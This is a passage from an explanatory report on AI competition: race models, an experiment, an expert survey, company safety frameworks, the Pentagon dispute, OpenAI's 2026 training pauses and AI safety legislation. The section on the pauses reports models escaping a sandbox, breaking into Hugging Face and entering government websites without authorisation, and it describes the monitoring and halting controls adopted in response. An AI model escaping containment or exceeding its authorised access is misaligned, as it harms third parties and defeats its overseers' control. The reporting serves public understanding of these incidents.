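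A pause may hold without a threat if the danger is great enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, compares the value of winning, W, with the harm of an AI catastrophe, D. If the other side has paused, building AI alone brings W when it goes well and D when it doesn't. Pausing is better if the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

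Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and defect if the other won't. Both sides would keep to a pause if each were sure the other would, so the hard part is giving them that assurance. One reader objected that an executive might value winning much more than the essay suggests, because powerful AI could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Placing a higher value on winning would raise the threshold.

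### When can two profit-seeking companies slow down?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines these ideas in a model in which two companies can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research improves. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more advanced one is above the threshold. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

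The result depends on four quantities. Safety advances at speed g, a fraction of the companies' full speed. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The effective hazard summarises how dangerous it would be for both to race from the safety threshold onwards. It produces three situations:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
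- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down together. The upper limit is what a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is larger because the rival's progress continues to reduce the slower company's profits.

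In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the companies' full speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two limits. For each unit of initial profit, two tied companies would get 0.400 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing together. A company slightly ahead that slowed down against a rival that always raced would get 0.340. Both companies would therefore be better off pacing together, but neither would start pacing alone. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard would rule out unconditional racing.

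The companies in the model slow down because a disaster would end their own profits. The model leaves out harm to anyone else. When the hazard is low, racing is profitable for both companies, so they would race even if they were friendly and split the profits. Neither goodwill nor a better agreement between them can change that, because the people who bear the remaining danger are not in the negotiation. When the hazard is in the middle range, however, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

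Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can develop a model privately for some time before deploying it, which makes cooperation harder. If safety advances at half of full speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races too, the first company keeps its lead. When the danger is moderate, pacing can last only if the delay before deployment is short enough. When the danger is very high, pacing can last whatever the delay, and when it is low, the companies won't pace however open they are.

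This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In the later model, companies can respond to what they see, so information makes the threat of a response credible.

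Companies would not need to reveal their methods for this. The two economists suggest having outside evaluators such as METR work inside the companies and track their private progress. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October report protect its methods but give rivals less information. An evaluator could perhaps confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without disclosing how it built its models.

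### What if one leader thinks the other will never stop?

Personal distrust appears most clearly in an earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper begins with Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In the model, two companies advance until they decide to stop for good, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Neither is sure whether its rival is rational or a type that will never stop, whatever happens.

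In one model, trust is the probability that a company gives to its rival being rational. If each company would want to stop as long as the other did too, the outcome depends on the level of trust. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

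If Altman believed that Musk would keep racing regardless of what OpenAI did, that belief could keep both companies racing even if it were false. But a leader can dislike a rival and still find him predictable. The relevant trust is confidence that a competitor will stop when stopping is in its interest, and an outside inspector might provide that confidence better than friendship between the leaders would.

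Faster detection doesn't always help, though. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself. When the companies trust each other moderately, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Even faster monitoring restores that equilibrium, because a company that stops first then loses little before its rival follows.

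### When does competition do no harm?

Even these models contain cases in which rivalry is harmless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with ignorant teams, everyone takes full precautions if μ is at least e × n. Five teams with maximum enmity (1) would be perfectly safe if μ were 5, because cutting safety would hardly improve any team's chances of winning. When each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can reduce the danger. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the probability of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

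How far companies develop a technology also depends on how they divide the rewards. Fudenberg and Koh show in one example that, if companies can see each other stop and share the prize equally whatever they do, they develop the technology no further than a monopolist would. The monopolist might still develop it further than is good for everyone else, since it too counts only its own losses.

In Gan's model, open source could have a similar effect. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would affect the danger and arrival date for all of them. Three separate companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. Releasing model weights, as Meta does, would not be enough either,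 because outsiders can run a model without learning everything its makers learned while building it.

Gan's common rule reduces danger because safety researchers learn something useful with each extra month. If they learned nothing, a longer takeoff period would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems. In that version of the model, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

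## Do companies give way on safety when a rival will not hold back?

Companies have sometimes given way on safety because of a rival, but less consistently than economic models of a race predict. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development unilaterally if it did not know how to make a new model safe. At about the same time it refused to give up two limits on military use of Claude, even though OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon instead, and lost its Pentagon work as a result. Later that year OpenAI twice paused training while its rivals continued. So far, companies have been more willing to accept a limited loss, such as one customer or a few weeks of training, than to promise to stop for as long as safety requires.

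### What happened when people played the race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in a race like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

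In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

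Players who chose Unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, though only those who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds with a maximum of 60% faced a 30% risk.

These rules made a little recklessness very attractive. In a nine-round game, which is the expected length, a player's average earnings in points would be:

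| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the opponent never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player could beat a careful opponent by choosing Unsafe just once, with little downside even when the maximum risk was 90%. But if both players kept choosing Unsafe at the two higher risk levels, they earned far less than two careful players would have.

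From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 90% group was no more careful than the 60% group, though the researchers had predicted it would be. Judging from the table, this may be because a single Unsafe choice had almost the same payoff in both groups. Also contrary to the researchers' expectation, a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles before the race, didn't predict Unsafe choices.

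The higher figure for the 10% group is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group after seeing their first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65% to 70%. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the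 usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048). In a similar analysis that left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Falling behind may make a careful player take risks, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes players in general more reckless.

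The players matched each other's risks even though they were anonymous and had no history with each other, which fits the models in which the prize, rather than hostility, drives the race. But because every player had a rival and the same prize to win, the experiment can't show how much the competition added to the risks people took.

An Unsafe player risked only their own winnings, while an AI company can harm people who have no share in its profits, which might make it more reckless. A company also has employees who can resign, customers who can leave and regulators who can investigate, which might make it more careful. Companies can also talk to each other, sign agreements and let someone inspect their work, which the players could not do. The experiment makes it more believable that one company's risk-taking encourages another's, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is at OpenAI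 or Anthropic.

### How worried are experts about the race?

Many specialists consider competition one of the more serious dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop and deploy AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

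The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 over the next five years, tied with two other risks for the highest rating. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an accident that killed nobody would count if its losses were that large.

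The estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The researchers caution that risks with high starting estimates have more room to fall, but competitive dynamics started lower and still fell further in proportion. This suggests that the experts consider the risk from competition easier to reduce than the risk from dangerous capabilities.

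The survey did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few reporting rules. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and no risk had more than 163 raters. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Han, who helped run the race experiment, also co-wrote this study. When all the experts could name their three biggest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The study is a useful record of informed opinion, but it contains no observations of what companies do when a rival takes a risk.

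### What companies' own rules allow

Some companies have put in writing that a rival's behaviour could change their own. The clearest provision is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework it updated that April. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. Before doing so, OpenAI must:

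- rigorously confirm that this has happened;
- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that OpenAI adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone build a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model instead of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's refusal to help prevents less harm than before. This reasoning makes some sense for misuse but much less for a model that might act against its makers' intentions, because a second uncontrolled system adds a new danger even if one already exists.

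The last condition also limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a reckless rival's rate 3, OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 2. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, but both could end up just above the least careful company in the industry if they believed this added little to the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported immediate objections to the clause from critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

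Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, but would then also press the US government to regulate. Its 2026 revision went further. According to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Anthropic would no longer hold back unilaterally from developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make it safe. OpenAI's clause requires evidence that a particular rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic's revision covers what it will do before then, while a dangerous model is still in development.

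Google DeepMind took a third approach in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some protections for the whole industry, saying they would do little good unless every relevant company adopted them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. This is less specific than OpenAI's clause, with no comparable list of what Google DeepMind must prove or announce before deciding that its rivals have not done enough.

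No company is known to have used a clause of this kind. If OpenAI had used its clause and followed its own conditions, the public would have heard about it. But this is weak evidence that companies are keeping their safety commitments, since a company that finds a promise too hard to keep can rewrite its policy instead of invoking an exception. Anthropic did that in 2026. When OpenAI published *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

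### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was much less flexible about how its customers could use Claude. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic still accepted some military work. In the week the dispute peaked, the US military was using Claude in Iran, in a system that helps choose targets.

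In late February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the government considers a security danger. Amodei called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and "gaslighting" in an angry message to Anthropic's staff that Friday, Goldman reported after the message leaked.

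OpenAI defended its terms by saying they protected the same principles. Its agreement let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, but OpenAI pointed to existing law and its own technical controls as barriers to mass domestic surveillance and AI-directed weapons. The disagreement was therefore partly about who should enforce the limits, since Anthropic wanted a promise it could hold the government to, whatever the law permitted. An outsider could reasonably think OpenAI's arrangement was weaker without thinking Altman had lied about it.

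The quarrel between the chief executives did not divide their staff in the same way. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI, the companies that might replace Anthropic, signed an open letter supporting its two limits.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

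The limits might not have survived even if OpenAI had insisted on them too. The Pentagon would have lost one alternative to Claude, but xAI had also signed an agreement. A joint refusal works only if every company with a good enough model takes part. Suppose, as an illustration, that each company has an 80% chance of refusing and decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse would be 64% with two companies and only 41% with four. A public agreement might raise those chances by making each company more confident in the others, but it would also make the only company still willing to sign with the Pentagon more valuable.

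A united industry would have been much harder to punish. The government can exclude one supplier when another is ready to replace it, but excluding every frontier company would have meant giving up the technology it wanted. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that trains and updates a model has a similar ability, but the government can more easily act on that concern against one company than against all of them.

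A common position might therefore have held if all the leading companies had joined, but the hostility between Altman and Amodei was only one obstacle. Amodei wrote his message after OpenAI's deal, so the message can't have caused the deal, although older distrust may have made a joint approach less likely. Even if the two men had completely reconciled, that would not have committed Musk to joining them. A law against the two uses would have bound the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

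The dispute also shows that a company can give way on one kind of safety rule and not on another. Within a short period, Anthropic kept its limits on military use and dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. Losing the Pentagon as a customer was expensive, but Anthropic could still sell to everyone else and train better models. An open-ended halt in development could eventually have driven away customers of every kind. The military limits may also have helped Anthropic with employees and customers who agreed with them, while a halt in training would have had less obvious commercial benefits.

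### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival had just said that it did not need to. The immediate cause was a problem with OpenAI's own models. In July they had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found that its next model, Astra, might have reached "critical" capability in cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its framework. On August 18 it announced that it was pausing some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

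The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller tests, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other workloads stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and that safety research was among the first to move.

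OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That estimate puts a number on the "alignment tax" for one safeguard, which economists usually leave as a symbol in an equation.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI did not treat Anthropic's decision to continue as a reason to do the same. That decision doesn't prove that Anthropic was reckless. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, but Anthropic said testers had given them internet access by mistake and they had not escaped a sandbox. The companies may have had different problems, or Anthropic may have been too confident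 in its safeguards.

OpenAI had also bound itself, in its 2025 framework, to halt further development of a model with critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. The August pause is evidence that a company can keep to a written rule despite competition, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after the announcement. It now rates the model's cyber capability as critical, and test results in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) support that rating. The framework allows the release of such a model if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

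A week after the launch, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage may find it easier to slow down, since it can use chips from a paused training run to serve customers. Altman said publicly that safety, not business pressure, had to determine OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

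OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, without waiting for an agreement. It did so after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. On September 28 OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

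OpenAI improved its safety practices while its rivals were free to move ahead. By the time training resumed on October 1, it had called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It later described more concrete changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*: its frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models keep testing the barriers around that training, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

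The second pause lasted 11 days. On METR's trend of task length doubling every 131 days, a company that lost 11 days and never made them up would be about 6% behind where it would otherwise have been. The loss could be larger if customers or researchers left during the pause, or smaller if the staff used the time well. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from November 30, OpenAI said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage. It has a reason to emphasise that disadvantage, because the post argues for limits that would apply to every company.

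OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into government websites can expose the company that built it to lawsuits and investigations, much as the player who took the risk in the experiment suffered the setback. A company has less reason to pause over a danger that would mostly harm strangers or appear only years later. OpenAI paused after incidents, which is little evidence of whether it would stop because of a forecast.

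Competition for researchers may even have helped. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, as had two others who had led safety or alignment work. In 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, had moved to Anthropic after complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Researchers who can move to a rival have more power to object than those who would have to leave the field to quit. If OpenAI had been the only frontier company, its management would have had less to fear from resignations.

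Neither pause tested what OpenAI would do if it had to stop for six months while Anthropic and Google released better models. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are safe. OpenAI's November proposal would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability, but it did not specify the first level or what a company would have to show to pass it.

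## Have disagreements among AI companies weakened safety laws?

Disagreements among AI companies explain only a small part of what has happened to AI safety laws. When a strict bill failed or lost its strongest provisions, several large companies had usually opposed it, along with investors and other politicians. Anthropic has sometimes supported a bill that other companies opposed, but only after legislators had made it milder. Disagreements may have done more damage at the federal level, where people from rival companies financed opposing election campaigns and Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the November 2026 elections.

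Most of the fighting has been over five measures:

- SB 1047 was a California bill of 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and follow a written safety plan.
- SB 53 is the law California adopted a year later. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.
- The RAISE Act is New York's version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.
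- Federal pre-emption would stop states from enforcing laws like these. Congress has considered several versions since 2025.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The companies took these positions:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
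| SB 1047 | Opposed | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| SB 53 | Did not back it | Endorsed | Did not back it | Did not back it, but welcomed it once signed | Did not back it |
| RAISE Act | Supported the final version | Had doubts about the first version, supported the final one | No prominent position | Belonged to a group that opposed it | No prominent position |
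| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Wanted federal rules instead of state ones | Opposed | In favour | In favour | No prominent position |
| EU code | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |

The texts changed as follows:

| Measure | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Legislators dropped a new state regulator and limited the state's power to act before any harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
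| SB 53 | Legislators dropped mandatory outside audits | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The governor cut the maximum fines by 90% and dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Signed in December 2025 |
| Federal pre-emption | The proposed ban shrank from ten years to three, and the later draft added audits | The Senate rejected the first version, and the second had not passed by the November 2026 elections |
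| EU code | Drafters took large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every company must assess | Published in July 2025 |

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or needed more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone attack public infrastructure or build a weapon of mass destruction. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

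Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI. In a five-page letter, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected more specifically to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta feared that developers who released open weights would be held responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, although they keep the weights of their best models private and had much less to fear from this.

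OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters on August 21. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on safety but argued that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter of national security, which the federal government should handle. On this view, the bill itself was the source of fragmentation. OpenAI wrote that if states competed with the federal government for scarce experts, the result would be "a less effective and more fragmented policy".

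Anthropic (2024) accepted that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would pass them in time. So the two rivals disagreed partly about how soon Congress would act, and more than two years later it still had not.

Earlier that summer, Anthropic had also helped to change the bill by offering its support if legislators made certain amendments. They then dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and sharply limited the state's power to punish a company before any harm occurred. Anthropic described the new text as halfway between its own proposal and the original. It still did not endorse the bill outright. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain.

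The amendments are the best evidence that divisions in the industry can weaken a bill. Wiener had a chance to win over an important company by removing provisions it disliked, and he would have had less reason to remove them if every company had been certain to oppose any version. But he was also responding to critics among startups and open-source developers, and the amended bill was still much stricter than any AI safety law California has passed since. It kept mandatory audits and tied a company's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its safety plan.

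Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. Taken literally, the first objection supports a law that covers more companies, which is not what Google and Meta had asked for. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

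The reasons Newsom gave for his veto may not have been his real reasons. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had warned earlier in the year that overregulation could put the state "in a perilous position". He was also under pressure from his own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco Mayor London Breed all opposed the bill, according to Fortune (2024). In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but said that substantial problems remained.

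Investors and other businesses also opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would discourage investment and weaken the United States' lead. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, partly because it thought the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability on companies that had done nothing wrong.

But the bill had Anthropic's qualified approval and a post from Musk, who called his support "a tough call", as Fortune reported. Newsom would have found the veto easier if both had opposed the bill, and much harder to explain if OpenAI, Google and Meta had supported it. So the split probably helped the bill, compared with an industry united against it, but the bill was hurt because most of the large companies opposed it. Their own influence is hard to isolate because OpenAI's letter cited objections from members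 of Congress, who were repeating some of the industry's concerns.

### A milder law in California

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts to recommend rules for frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener based SB 53 largely on their work, and it required less than SB 1047 had. According to Senator Wiener's office, SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and "establish a level playing field". A company could no longer gain an advantage by quietly abandoning a promise that its rivals still kept. But each company still chooses its own danger thresholds, so the law does more to expose weak safety frameworks than to forbid them.

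In early September 2025, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Technology companies had fought such requirements before, and Anthropic had worried in its 2024 letter that badly designed audits might distract from the core dangers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI, by contrast, had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29.

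Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back the bill, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Fortune, 2025). Its support probably helped, but the bill had other advantages. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed the bill, although that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. More importantly, Newsom had commissioned the report the bill followed, and after vetoing SB 1047 he had reason to show he would sign an AI safety bill.

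Anthropic contributed mainly by publicly accepting the rules as a frontier company, which made it harder for competitors to argue that nobody could comply. In December it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The other companies also had to change little, since most already published some kind of safety framework.

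### New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic was slow to support the bill, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that such fines could hurt smaller developers. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta helped found, called the bill unworkable.

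Hochul negotiated a rewrite that brought the bill close to California's law. It removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York remained stricter in some ways. For example, companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law when Hochul signed it. California's SB 53 was about to impose many of the same duties on them from January, so they gave up little by supporting the New York law. Their agreement came too late to save the original bill, but their earlier differences don't seem to be why it was weakened. Hochul made the biggest cuts after hearing from an industry that mostly wanted them.

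In Europe, the companies disagreed about whether to sign the EU's AI code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta announced its refusal after the European Commission had published the final text, so the refusal could not weaken the wording, though Meta and other companies had lobbied while experts were drafting it.

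Under the code, developers of the most powerful models should bring in independent evaluators in many cases. California removed a similar provision from SB 53. Disagreement does less damage to policy when a law backs voluntary rules such as the code. Meta can ignore the code, but it must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. In the United States, a company that abandons a voluntary commitment may have no legal duty left.

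### The fight over federal pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Google and Meta supported the ban, while Anthropic opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it because they wanted to keep their own powers, and child-safety groups because they feared losing state protections unrelated to frontier models. The margin was too large for Anthropic to have been responsible.

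Anthropic's position hurt it politically. In October 2025, according to Nolan, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He worried that regulation would crush startups and leave large companies in control. That concern is reasonable for safety laws in general but weaker for SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

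In December, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws, ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Companies that wanted a single national rule still needed Congress to pass one.

The most serious attempt came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo an audit every six months, a requirement that would have gone well beyond SB 53. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats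 rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

None of these critics was an AI company. The draft would have replaced state laws with audits that did not yet exist, and many people who valued those laws would have rejected it even if every laboratory had endorsed it. In September, McDaniel (2026), writing for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way to do it. By the end of that month, a federal plan for a standards body had also stalled. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one about electricity costs.

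The deadlock left the country without mandatory audits, but it also kept SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place. If Anthropic had joined Google and Meta in supporting the ten-year ban, the ban's opponents would have lost their only ally among the frontier companies. The split in the industry probably protected these safety laws, though the Senate vote suggests they would have survived without it.

### Opposing election campaigns

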